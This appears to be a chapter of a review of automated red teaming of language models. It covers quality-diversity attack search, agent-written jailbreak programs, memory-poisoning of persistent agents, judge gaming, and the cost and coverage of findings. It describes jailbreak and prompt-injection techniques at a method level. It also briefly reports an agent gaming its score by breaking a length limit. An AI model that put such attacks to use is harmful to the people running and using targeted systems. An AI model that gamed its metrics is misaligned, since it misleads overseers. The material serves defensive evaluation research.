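Quality-diversity search keeps the best attack found of each type, rather than a single best attack overall. The usual method is MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm from 2015. Researchers first choose two or more axes, which divide the possible attacks into the cells of a grid called the archive. The program then picks a stored attack, alters it, tests the result and works out which cell it belongs to. It stores the new attack if that cell is empty or holds a weaker one, and otherwise discards it.

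A small archive for the shop's chatbot might have two rules on one axis and two kinds of pressure on the other, with attacks scored from 0 to 10. The search starts with two attacks that claim authority, one asking for a late refund (score 6) and one asking for a customer's address (score 2). The two cells for invented emergencies start empty.

| Round | Attack chosen | New attack | Score | Result |
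|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund, authority (6) | Refund, emergency | 3 | Fills an empty cell |
| 2 | Refund, authority (6) | Address, authority | 5 | Replaces the 2 |
| 3 | Refund, emergency (3) | Address, emergency | 7 | Fills an empty cell |
| 4 | Address, emergency (7) | Refund, emergency | 2 | Loses to the 3 |

After four rounds, the archive looks like this:

| | Claimed authority | Invented emergency |
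|---|---|---|
| Late refund | 6 | 3 |
| Customer's address | 5 | 7 |

A search that kept only its best attack would have discarded the one that scored 3 in round 1, so it could not have developed that attack into the one that scored 7 in round 3.

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used this method with a grid of ten risk categories and ten attack styles. The program first picks which cell to improve, favouring those with weak attacks, and a language model rewrites a stored attack to fit that cell. A judge compares the target's replies to the new attack and the cell's current one, and the program keeps the attack that drew the more harmful reply. After 2,000 rounds against Llama 2-chat 7B, a 2023 model, about 92% of the 100 stored attacks succeeded. Versions that wrote every attack from scratch, or altered attacks only within their own cells, did worse, which suggests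 that an attack in one cell helps to find attacks for others.

A search can fill different cells of the grid with light edits of the same effective prompts. To prevent this, Samvelyan and colleagues discarded new attacks whose wording was too close to the attack they came from, which removed about 24% of them. Without this filter, 99% of the attacks in the archive succeeded, but the similarity among them rose from 0.42 to 0.79, on a scale where 1 means identical wording.

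The researchers also used the attacks to repair the model, training Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse 1,200 of them. The success rate on 300 other attacks fell from 92% to 0.3%, so the repair seemed almost complete when tested on a fixed set. But the search can adapt to the model it targets, and when they ran it again on the repaired model, 39% of the attacks in the new archive succeeded.

### The axes are a taxonomy

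Rainbow Teaming's two axes are a taxonomy of harm and one of mechanism, like the axes of the test grids in top-down red teaming. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) presents its labelled cells as an attack taxonomy. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) divides its archive into 252 cells, using six strategies, six encodings and seven categories of harm. A program can fill such a grid much faster than people can, and may find combinations that nobody has tried. But it cannot add a row or column, so the small archive above would have no cell for a photograph of a forged receipt.

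New mechanisms can still turn up inside an existing cell. An attack stored under "role play" might work for a reason nobody has described, but it would look like any other role play until someone examined it. The labels may also be wrong, because Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell before writing the attack and so doesn't use a classifier to check that the result belongs there.

*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) warns that a five-by-five grid does not cover the space of possible texts. Instead of using a grid, *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups attacks by comparing their texts. This removes the need for labels chosen in advance, but the similarity of two texts does not reliably show whether they exploit the same weakness.

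### Learning which of the crowd's tactics to combine

A search can start with material people have already collected instead of inventing attacks. WildTeaming, a 2024 system, draws on about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 jailbreak tactics gathered from the internet. It combines them at random and gives the result to an attacking model as instructions. There are more than 8 trillion possible combinations of one request and two tactics, so a random search can test only a tiny fraction of them.

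Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, replaced the random choice with a small neural network that learns during the search. In each trial, the network estimates how likely each of 500 random combinations is to succeed and how uncertain that estimate is. It then draws a score for each combination from a normal distribution, with the estimate as the mean and the uncertainty as the spread, and tries the highest-scoring combination.

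The random draw lets the search sometimes try untested ideas. Suppose the network predicts a score of 0.5 for a familiar combination, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.3 for an unfamiliar one, with a standard deviation of 0.2. With only these two to choose from, the unfamiliar combination would get the higher draw about one time in six. A single setting controls the network's initial uncertainty. Zymet and colleagues tested a "subtle" version that explores widely and an "aggressive" version that concentrates on what works. The table shows the results of 10,000 trials against Llama-3-70B, a 2024 model, with one tactic per attack.

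| | Random choice | Subtle | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| Different requests among them | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Different tactics among them | 876 | 1,414 | 2,933 |
| Average similarity of requests | 0.146 | 0.152 | 0.240 |

The aggressive version had nearly three times as many successes as the subtle one, but they covered fewer requests. It used each successful request about four times on average, with different tactics. A developer who wants to know which requests get through would learn more from the subtle version. The pattern was the same on the other two targets, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.3-70B. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* reported that the system more than doubled WildTeaming's success rate, but only the aggressive version did, while the subtle version raised it by 35% to 77%.

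Thousands of tactics may represent only a few ideas. When Zymet and colleagues grouped the subtle version's successes against Llama-3-70B by meaning, they found 14 topics and nine families of tactics, which matched the categories WildTeaming had already described. The system is therefore good at finding which known tactics work on a particular model, but there is little sign that it finds new ones. Zymet and colleagues acknowledge that methods that invent their own tactics are still valuable for finding new ones.

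### Agents that write the search program

AutoRISE, the search program that came closest to the hypothesis-testing system AHA, changes its own method of attack. In *AutoRISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) gave Claude Code, a coding agent, a program that generates jailbreaks. In each round, the agent reads the latest results, edits the program and runs it against the target models. It keeps the edit if the overall score improves and otherwise restores the previous version.

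To test whether letting the agent write code mattered, the researchers ran three versions for 30 rounds each against GPT-4.1. In the later rounds, 46% of attacks succeeded when the agent could change only numerical settings, 64% when it could also add written descriptions of new techniques, and 79% when it had full control of the program.

The techniques the agent invents seem to depend on how hard the targets are to attack. Against four easier models, three of the techniques supplied at the start produced 90% of the successes. Against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, the supplied techniques succeeded only 1–2% of the time, and the agent added two others. One teaches the target a made-up cipher, and the other puts a long series of harmless examples before the harmful request. These two accounted for 97% of the 258 successes. Their novelty is doubtful, because the agent's instructions included a list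 of attack techniques and hints for frontier models, and in 2024 researchers had already described attacks that use many examples.

*Claudini* (2026) tests more directly how much such agents depend on existing work. Its agents wrote algorithms that use a model's internal calculations to build attacks. Against an OpenAI safety filter, the best new algorithm succeeded on 80% of unseen requests, and the best existing method on 48%. Most of the improvement came from combining published methods and adjusting their settings. On a related task, Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the error score to 0.12 with a library of 33 earlier methods, but only to 2.12 when it started with one method and internet access.

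### AutoRedClaw and failures that persist

Other systems search for attacks on agents that keep files between sessions. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenClaw and similar assistants, which store instructions, memories and reusable skills. If the shop used such an assistant, a supplier's email might cause it to save a false refund rule in its memory, which it could then follow weeks later.

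AutoRedClaw generates the user's task, the attack, and the files and web pages needed to run both. It works from a grid of nine risks and twelve attack strategies, and splits each attack into two stages. An "inject" case tests whether outside material can get the agent to save a harmful instruction. A "trigger" case starts with the instruction already in place and tests whether the agent acts on it. The program counts the successful cases for each combination and steers the generator towards neglected combinations and away from familiar patterns.

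After 1,500 generated cases, about 20% of inject cases and 46% of trigger cases had succeeded against OpenClaw, and generating them cost at most $0.10 per success. Li and colleagues then built a benchmark of 330 cases and ran it on seven agent systems. The file that describes the agent's personality was the easiest to poison, with an average success rate of 42.7%. The file of general instructions, once poisoned, led to the harmful action most often, in 50.9% of attacks. Developers can use this difference to decide which files to protect from changes and which to trust less.

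The benchmark's overall success rates are harder to interpret because Li and colleagues kept cases that had already succeeded against OpenClaw running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Unsurprisingly, that combination later failed 81% of the inject cases and 91% of the trigger cases. The same selection probably explains part of why the benchmark's success rates are higher than those of older benchmarks.

Li and colleagues measured diversity by counting the combinations of risk and strategy that had at least one successful attack. Within the first 500 successes, the search had covered more than 95 of the 108 combinations for trigger cases and more than 65 for inject cases. This shows that the generator followed its instructions to vary risks and strategies, but attacks in different combinations may still use the same trick because the program assigns a scenario before writing the attack.

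Attacks that a search counts as different can lead an agent to take the same actions. *T-MAP* (2026) ran a quality-diversity search with 64 cells against agents based on GPT-5-mini in five environments, including email and a web browser. On average, attacks in about 37 cells led the agent to complete the harmful task, but they produced only about 22 different sequences of tool calls. The paper cautions that archive coverage is not a definitive measure of diversity.

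### Gaming the judge

A search program collects attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes along with those that really succeed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* distinguishes implicit from explicit judge hacking. Implicit judge hacking is a by-product of testing many replies. Explicit judge hacking occurs when the program uses the judge's score to improve its attacks, which can steer it toward replies the judge wrongly accepts.

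The implicit form becomes a serious problem when many attempts are allowed. Zymet and colleagues also tested their system on HarmBench, a collection of harmful behaviours. They allowed up to 150 attempts at each behaviour and reported success on 93.4% of behaviours for Llama-3-70B. If a judge wrongly accepted 1% of replies, and its errors were independent, a model that never did anything harmful would still be counted as failing on 1 − 0.99^150, or 78%, of behaviours. Real errors are probably not independent, so the 93.4% isn't necessarily wrong, but such a result needs a very accurate judge or a human check.

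A judge's errors can also become permanent. *REPRO* (2026), which reports a 100% success rate, acknowledges that its search marks a behaviour as solved once the judge accepts a reply and never examines it again. Other judges also gave 100%, but the paper says this does not set an upper limit on the number of false successes the search may have collected. In Rainbow Teaming's cybersecurity tests, an automated judge accepted every attack in the archives for four models, while human experts accepted 80% to 94%.

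Before starting the main search, Gautam and colleagues found that their judges' original scoring instructions did not distinguish discussing a harmful topic from giving harmful help. On average, only 66.5% of the replies the judges flagged were harmful according to human labels. New instructions raised this to 91.3%, while the share of harmful replies that the judges caught fell from 90.6% to 86.0%. The change was worthwhile because false positives accumulate during a search. However, the researchers measured accuracy on existing datasets, not on replies that a search had selected.

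When the target is an agent, a program can often check the outcome directly. AutoRedClaw checks whether a file has changed or a message has been sent, and rejects cases where the harmful condition is already true before the agent starts. Direct measurements can still mislead if the agent running the search can get around the rules. In one *Claudini* run, Claude ran out of real improvements and began to exceed the length limit, try many random starting points and reuse its previous best answers. Its training score improved, but its results on unseen targets did not. This is a good reason to keep some targets, and preferably a second judge, out of the search.

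### Scores that ignore severity

A search with a perfect judge can still pursue the wrong thing. AutoRISE's score is

0.6 × success rate + 0.1 × (variety + novelty + category coverage + target coverage).

Its judges also rate the severity of each reply from 0 to 5, but the score omits this rating. Fifty mildly harmful replies therefore count for more than ten that could help someone cause a disaster. The other terms have limited influence, since a 10-point rise in success is worth as much as a 60-point rise in novelty. An attack counts as novel if it differs from those of the previous three rounds, so an old attack can count as novel again after going unused for three rounds.

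Scoring rules can give credit for replies that have little to do with the request. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* gives 1 point for a harmful, relevant reply and 0.7 for one that is harmful but off-target. It counts both as successes, so an attack meant to elicit instructions for fraud could succeed if the model replied with an insult.

Agents often fail to complete a harmful task even when they don't refuse it. *T-MAP* separates refusals, errors, partly completed attacks and fully completed ones. In its tests of a search modelled on Rainbow Teaming, the agent refused in 23.1% of cases and completed the harmful task in 32.5%. Counting every non-refusal as a success would have given a success rate of 76.9%.

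### What the attacker doesn't know or won't write

Even with a good score, a search depends on the attacking model to propose useful tests. Perez and colleagues warn that the model's biases make some topics and groups of people rare in its questions. They advise looking closely at small groups of failures, because a failure that is rare in the generated tests may be common among real users.

The attacker may also refuse to write attacks. AutoRISE and Tava's system both discard attacks that begin like a refusal, which is sensible but can leave some topics barely tested. Tava had to exclude one of 26 requests from the comparison of variety because the untrained attacker had written fewer than two valid attacks for it. If an attacker refuses to write about the most dangerous subjects, a report that lists only successful attacks will make the target look safest on those subjects, even though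 they were tested least. A red team should therefore count the attacker's refusals separately from the target's, and use another model or people to fill the gaps.

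## People and automated search on the same targets, and the cost of a finding

Two large studies from 2025 compared people with automated attacks on the same targets, with seemingly opposite results. In one, people broke every target, while a search program broke about two-thirds of them. In the other, people who attacked with programs succeeded far more often than people who typed their attacks by hand.

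### The 29 shared scenarios

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using several automated attacks and an online contest with more than 500 participants. The contest and one of the automated attacks, an evolutionary search, had 29 scenarios in common. Each scenario called for a prompt injection against an AI agent that combined a model, such as GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, with one of several defences.

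The search program used MAP-Elites, the same method as Rainbow Teaming. It ran once per scenario, with up to 800 queries to the target, and succeeded in 69% of the scenarios. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded.

The 100% figure combines the results of everyone who tried. Usually fewer than 500 people attempted a given scenario, but even if only 300 people tried and each had a 1% chance of success, there would be a 95% chance that at least one succeeded. The program had only one run, and Nasr and colleagues found that its results varied a lot between runs. It also usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. If a run has a 30% chance of breaking a hard scenario and makes no progress after 200 queries, splitting the same 800 queries into four separate runs would raise the chance to 76%.

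The gap is much smaller when the program is compared with individuals. Only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75% (about 22 scenarios), the program succeeded in 69% (20), and the other two contestants did worse than the program. People also spent more effort on some scenarios than on others, while the program had the same limit on each. Anyone who attempted all 29 was probably more committed than most, so the program might well have beaten a typical contestant.

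The contest's rules make its raw success rates hard to use. A success scored 5,000 points minus the number of tokens in the attack, and the shortest successful attack on each challenge earned $200, so contestants had reason to keep shortening attacks that already worked. The contest also required the agent to finish the user's task, but the paper's main results count only the harmful action, as in the automated tests. For a few pairings of model and defence, the success rate in the contest's tables is 0.0%. If those pairings are among the 29, the perfect collective score depends on very few successes there, or on attacks that caused the harmful action but kept the agent from finishing the user's task.

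Nasr and colleagues saw many encodings, languages, formats and disguises in the program's attacks, but noticed no completely new strategy. They call this an impression "at a glance", and it concerns only the program, so it doesn't show that people found anything newer. Programs that use a model's internal calculations may be more original, since *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that people often miss the unnatural but effective inputs these programs find. However, Nasr and colleagues consider current attacks of this kind unreliable against language models.

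### The 30 Crucible challenges

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed the records of Crucible, a website where people practise attacking AI systems. In a typical challenge, the user has to get a model to reveal a secret string. Over 400 days ending in March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges. They could type their attacks into a chat window or send them from a program.

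| Denominator | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 4,214 of 214,271 | 1.97% |
| Pairs of one user and one challenge | 3,233 of 6,627 | 48.8% |
| Users who solved at least one challenge | about 986 of 1,674 | 58.9% |
| Challenges that at least one user solved | 30 of 30 | 100% |

Repeated attempts account for most of the difference between 1.97% and 48.8%. Users made an average of 32 attempts at each challenge they tried. If every attempt had an independent 1.97% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be 1 − 0.9803³², or 47%. This is close to the real figure partly by luck, because success rates and numbers of attempts varied widely. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.03% on the hardest challenge to 28% on the easiest. The hardest challenge received 55,201 attempts, about a quarter of the total, and one user made 37,698 attempts across the site.

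Users who sent at least some of their attacks from a program solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried that way, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. Within the first group, the rate was 76.9% for automation alone and 63.1% for a mix of the two methods. Mulla and colleagues recommend combining human creativity with automation, although the mixed approach did worse than automation alone in their data. Their advice may still be right, since some users probably turned to a program only after failing by hand, which would mean the mixed approach was used on harder challenges.

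The two groups also differed in how many attempts they made, averaging 472.5 with automation and 8.0 by hand. Mulla and colleagues give these as averages per session, but their 868 automated sessions would then contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the total for the whole site. If they are averages for each user on each challenge, they add up almost exactly to the site's total, so the table treats them that way.

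| | By hand | With a program |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of user and challenge | 6,280 | 347 |
| Pairs solved | 2,992 (47.6%) | 241 (69.5%) |
| Attempts | about 50,000 | about 164,000 |
| Attempts per solved pair | 17 | 680 |

Automation therefore needed about 40 times as many attempts for each challenge solved. This hardly matters when an attempt costs a fraction of a cent, but the higher success rate is therefore not evidence that the automated attacks were better.

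People who succeeded by hand were also faster, with a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automation. Mulla and colleagues point out that this is partly a selection effect, because people rarely write a program for a challenge they can solve by hand in two minutes.

### Who counted as automated

Crucible's users did not report whether they were using a program, so Mulla and colleagues had to infer this afterwards. They first labelled sessions of ten or fewer attempts as manual, and sessions with more than 1,000 attempts, or more than 40 within a minute, as automated. They then used a statistical classifier and two language models to help with the less obvious sessions. Claude 3.7 labelled 580 sessions as automated, while GPT-4o labelled 881.

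These rules could distort the comparison. A program that succeeded on its fifth attempt would at first be labelled manual, which would make manual work look faster. A person who patiently typed many attempts by hand could end up in the automated group. The label therefore partly measures persistence, which improves the chance of success with or without a program.

Users also chose their own methods, and those who can write an attack program probably know more about security. Differences between challenges don't explain the gap, because the automated group had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, but some of those comparisons rest on very few people. On the *turtle* challenge, only about four users had a program, and three of them succeeded. The researchers would have had to assign people to methods at random to separate the effect of automation from that of skill.

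All the authors worked for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible and offers a platform for automated red teaming, so the company has a commercial interest in the result. The people who ran the contest for Nasr and colleagues came from HackAPrompt, which organises such competitions and so has a similar interest on the other side.

### Why the results seem to disagree

The headline results use different units. Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken by people if anyone succeeded, while Mulla and colleagues counted each user's result on each challenge separately. By the first method, users working by hand solved 28 of the 30 Crucible challenges, and users with programs solved 29.

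| What counts as a success | People, or work by hand | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared scenarios: anyone succeeds, against one program run | 100% | 69% |
| Shared scenarios: best individual, against one program run | 75% | 69% |
| Crucible: anyone solves the challenge | 93% | 97% |
| Crucible: each user's result counts separately | 47.6% | 69.5% |

Automation's 22-point lead on Crucible shrinks to a single challenge when results are counted by challenge. Both studies therefore fit the explanation that a large crowd usually includes someone who can break a given target, but that a program often does better than an individual member of the crowd.

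"Automation" also refers to different things in the studies. The search program ran without human guidance, while the people in Crucible's automated group chose what to automate and could change their programs as they went. The Crucible result is therefore better evidence for giving red-teamers good tools than for replacing them.

### Agents that finish in minutes

In *AIRTBench*, Dawson, Mulla and colleagues (2025) had agents attempt 70 Crucible challenges without human help. The agents could write and run Python code, and normally had ten runs per challenge, with up to 100 steps per run. The best agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 challenges (61%) at least once and succeeded in 46.9% of its runs.

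Dawson and colleagues, who also worked for Dreadnode, report that agents were over 5,000 times as efficient as people on hard challenges. On *turtle*, for example, people took an average of 1,296.5 hours and the Claude agent took 8.9 minutes. The human average is equal to 54 full days, so it must include time away from the challenge. Mulla and colleagues say that in their own analysis, solve times on Crucible run from the first attempt to the successful one, including all breaks. The agent's 8.9 minutes is running time and leaves out its nine failed runs.

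People had also solved some challenges that no agent could. For example, 99 of the 444 people who tried *extractor2* had solved it. The agents used models from early 2025 or before, so agents with newer models would probably solve more.

More recently, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), who also work for Dreadnode, say in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* that their agent reduces red teaming from weeks to hours. The agent takes a goal in plain English, chooses the attacks, writes and runs the code, and organises the results. In their test on Llama Scout, a Meta model from 2025, it launched 674 attacks on 68 goals, using 7,727 trials, in about three hours.

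Dheekonda and colleagues timed their three-hour test, but they didn't time the weeks of manual work they compare it with, since no expert did the same job by hand. The test also used only a few of the available attack methods. They say their full assessments take days, which would still be much faster if the same work used to take weeks.

Of the 674 attacks, the system labelled 401 as full jailbreaks, 20 as partial and 253 as refusals, so only 62% succeeded, even counting the partial ones. The reported success rate of 85% instead matches the 573 "findings", 152 of which were of low severity. The other 421 equal the number of full and partial jailbreaks, so the 85% appears to include 152 replies that the system itself labelled as refusals.

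Someone still has to check the findings. At five minutes each, reviewing all 573 would take about 48 hours, or 16 times as long as the attacks took.

### What a finding costs

Suppose a red-teaming exercise costs C in total and makes N attempts, S of which are confirmed successes. If those successes belong to M distinct failure modes, then

cost per attempt = C / N

cost per success = C / S

cost per failure mode = C / M = (C / N) × (N / S) × (S / M).

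The last term, S / M, is the average number of successes per failure mode, which rises when a team repeats one trick. The total cost C should include wages or prizes, model usage, the staff who prepare the test, the judge, and triage of everything the judge flags.

The 2026 prompt injection contest on Gray Swan's Arena offered $40,000 in prizes and produced 8,648 successes, or about $4.60 each, but that figure leaves out most of the cost. If an expert paid $60 an hour spent ten minutes reviewing each success, the review would cost about $86,000, more than twice the prize money. If each of the contestants' 271,588 attempts took one minute, they worked for about 4,500 hours, and the prizes came to less than $9 an hour. A company that hired people to do the same work would have to pay much more.

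The $4.60 is also a poor measure of the price of learning something new. The prize money per failure mode was $80 if the successes belonged to 500 failure modes, or $800 if they belonged to 50. The organisers also could not expect another $4.60 to buy another success, because they had fixed the prize fund in advance and the number of successes depended on who took part.

Paid experts look far more expensive. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), researchers hired seven experts through a specialist company to attack AI agents with prompt injections. Their 144 hours of work cost about $20,000, or $139 an hour. They submitted 2,894 attacks, of which 386 worked on at least one model.

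| | Open contest | Seven paid experts |
|---|---|---|
| Spending included | $40,000 in prizes | about $20,000 in fees |
| Cost per attempt | $0.15 | $6.91 |
| Cost per success | $4.63 | $51.81 |
| Cost per failure mode | unknown | unknown |

The elevenfold difference in cost per success doesn't mean that contests are eleven times as good value, because the experts' fees covered all their time, while the prizes covered only part of the contestants' time. The targets and rules for success also differed, and neither total includes the cost of running the models.

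The researchers also ran automated attackers on the same benchmark and scored every method on 45 pairs of user task and attack goal. The experts tested only 42 of these pairs and the other three counted as failures, so their success rate could not have exceeded 93%.

For agents, the cheapest success may not be the most useful one. Dawson and colleagues report average costs per run, and the other costs in this table are calculated from those averages.

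| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per run | $6.70 | $0.13 |
| Successful runs | 46.9% | 16.9% |
| Cost per successful run | $14.29 | $0.77 |
| Challenges solved, out of 70 | 43 | 27 |
| Cost per challenge solved | $109 | $3.37 |

The Gemini agent was much cheaper per challenge but solved 16 fewer. A red team could run the cheap agent first and use the expensive one on the challenges it fails to solve. The team should also set a spending limit, because failed runs across all the models used almost six times as many tokens as successful ones, and the most expensive failed run cost $133.

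The cost of a finding also changes as developers improve their safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. At $139 an hour, the cost of an expert's time would have risen from $23 to about $970.

### FAR.AI's price for a reliable jailbreak

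In July 2026, the nonprofit research group FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models of the time. The paper defines a universal jailbreak as an attack that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

The researchers started with a taxonomy of 67 techniques, adapted mostly from public sources. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer chose combinations for another 500. None of the attacks changed in response to the models' replies. The researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per field. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 more, and if it passed again, they tried it on the full set of 72.

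| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost, random attacks | $58 | $278 | none found | none found |

The average cost is the amount spent on testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. It covers only the use of the models, not the work of collecting techniques and writing the toolkit. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says the figures are for an attacker who already has the toolkit and measure how hard an attack is to find, not its market price.

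The definition of cost has a huge effect. For cyberattacks with Grok 4.5, the average is $24. Timm and colleagues also estimate what an attacker would spend to find just one universal jailbreak and confirm that it is reliable. That comes to $206 for an attacker who screens each candidate cheaply first, and $954 for one who gives every candidate the full test. The estimate multiplies four quantities:

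cost = price per query × queries per candidate × candidates tried × redundancy factor.

The full test takes 103 queries per candidate, and the first eight are the screening. If a share s of candidates passes the screening, the average is 8 + 95s queries per candidate. If 10% pass, the average is 17.5 queries instead of 103, so most of the saving comes from dropping bad candidates early.

The redundancy factor is meant to account for near-duplicates. Timm and colleagues measure the overlap between two attacks as the number of components they share divided by the number of different components in the two combined. Suppose there are ten equally strong jailbreaks and the overlap between any two is 0.5. Their formula counts these as 10² / (10 + 90 × 0.5), or about 1.8, distinct jailbreaks. The redundancy factor is the actual number of jailbreaks divided by the number of distinct ones, which here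 is 5.5.

This correction is useful but doesn't quite fit the question, because multiplying by 5.5 gives a result closer to the cost per distinct weakness than the cost of a first success. An attacker who draws candidates at random will find the first of ten working jailbreaks just as quickly whether or not the ten resemble one another. Even as a cost per distinct weakness, the figure is imperfect, since two attacks with no components in common may exploit the same fault.

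Timm and colleagues found that their choices changed the prices but not the ranking of the models. The ranking of fields was less stable. Cyberattacks were Grok 4.5's weakest field by average cost, but finding and confirming one jailbreak cost $206 there, the most of the four fields in which the researchers found any, compared with $102 for chemical weapons. A developer deciding which field to fix first could reach opposite conclusions from the same tests, depending on which measure they used.

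For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is "more than $14,200" in every field. This is a statistical lower bound, because no attack succeeded. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 would. The bound is the same for both models, and for attackers with and without screening, so it doesn't show which model is safer. It also applies only to this toolkit. The researchers deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the target, which they say can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

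The judge's errors may also have hidden some universal jailbreaks. In a check against human labels, the judge missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failures as successes. If those rates applied to every attack, a jailbreak would have to work about 98% of the time to reach a measured rate of 75%. In biology the judge missed 33% of successes, so even a perfect attack would measure 67% on average. The researchers found no universal jailbreaks in biology for any of the four models. They did find ten for the older Grok 4.3, so the judge can't have missed successes at the same rate for every attack. Still, the failure to find any in biology for the four models is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

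### Taxonomy-guided work under the same budget

Neither Nasr and colleagues nor Mulla and colleagues tested taxonomy-guided red teaming, so their results don't show whether it finds more failures than a crowd or a search program for the same money. The comparison of hypothesis testing with search on coding agents included no human attackers, and the two methods made different numbers of attempts.

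FAR.AI's test comes closest for taxonomies. On Grok 4.5, 77% of its expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of random combinations. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 46% and 1.8%. Knowing which parts of a taxonomy to combine therefore made success 12 to 26 times as likely. But only one expert took part, and the costs don't include the expert's time. At the $139 an hour paid to the prompt injection experts, one day's work would add about $1,100.

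Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points as the random attacks, but more effectively, and did not uncover different kinds of weakness. Their evidence is that both sets of attacks succeeded most often in the same fields, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten combinations of model and field. However, the two methods could have exploited different mechanisms within each field. Both drew on the same 67 techniques, so neither had much chance of discovering a mechanism outside the taxonomy.

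A fair test would give a taxonomy-guided team, an open crowd and a search program the same models and the same total budget, including wages, computing and triage. Reviewers would confirm each success and group it with others of the same failure mode, without knowing which method produced it. Even then, the result would depend on the relative prices of labour and computing. At the rates in these studies, $20,000 buys either 144 hours of expert work or about 3,000 runs of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent.

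## Estimating coverage and novelty from the findings

Grouping successful attacks by failure mode shows how many modes a red team has found, but not how many it has missed. Suppose testers of the shop's chatbot have confirmed 200 failures, and reviewers have sorted them into 30 failure modes. The team's coverage is 30 divided by the total number of failure modes the chatbot has, which nobody knows. Coverage would be 75% if the total were 40, but only 10% if it were 300.

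A general-purpose model may not have a finite number of failure modes. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Architecture of Errors* that new kinds of failure can keep appearing without limit across all possible tasks, tools and users. A total makes sense only for a fixed deployment, such as one shop's chatbot with one set of rules. Even then, a published count depends on the categories researchers chose, which may not match the underlying failure modes.

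Arbuzov and colleagues propose that the number of known modes grows with the logarithm of the number of failures observed. With their cautious planning value, finding five more modes would take about 15 times as many failures. The evidence is thin because it comes from published collections of ordinary errors, which tend to have 8 to 20 categories whether they contain ten thousand failures or three hundred thousand. That may only reflect how many labels researchers find convenient. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal still needs to be tested by sampling failures within one deployment and plotting how many modes have appeared as the sample grows.

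### Substitutes for the missing total

Without a total, red teams report other numbers, such as category coverage, the share of a taxonomy's categories in which at least one attack succeeded. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) use it to evaluate AutoPI, a program that attacks agents with prompt injections. Their taxonomy has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. On one benchmark, AutoPI succeeded against the model Qwen3.6-35B with more than 90% of the techniques, and no other program they ran exceeded 65%.

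Every program's attacks were labelled by the same procedure, but AutoPI also uses the taxonomy to decide what to try, so the coverage measure favours it, as in the HARM comparison. Coverage also rises with the number of successful attacks, so a fair comparison needs random samples of the same size from each program's successes.

Category coverage can still show differences that a success rate misses. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment from *ASPIRE* (2026), another system for attacking agents. A version that only exploited known weaknesses succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 unique vulnerabilities, while a version that only explored succeeded 40.0% of the time and found 81.

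ASPIRE counts each combination of harmful consequence, injection method and source of the injected text as a separate vulnerability. The count can rise without a new failure mode, because the same trick counts twice if it works in both an email and an attachment. One success also marks a category as covered, even if many failures there remain unfound. Damianakis and Psounis report that Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker focused on one technique.

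*ASPIRE* also measures how evenly the findings are spread. If p is the share of findings in each of K categories, two common scores are

normalised entropy = −Σ p ln p / ln K

Gini–Simpson index = 1 − Σ p².

The Gini–Simpson index is the chance that two findings drawn at random belong to different categories. If 90 findings fall in one category and 10 in another, the index is 0.18 and the Shannon entropy is 0.47 bits. Repeating an attack from the rarer category 80 more times raises them to 0.5 and 1 bit, the highest possible values for two categories, even though the repeats reveal nothing new.

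Text diversity depends only on the wording of the attacks. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) describes two common measures. Self-BLEU measures how many short word sequences each attack shares with the others, so a low score means varied wording. Embedding diversity measures how far apart the attacks are in meaning, using lists of numbers, called embeddings, that represent the attacks.

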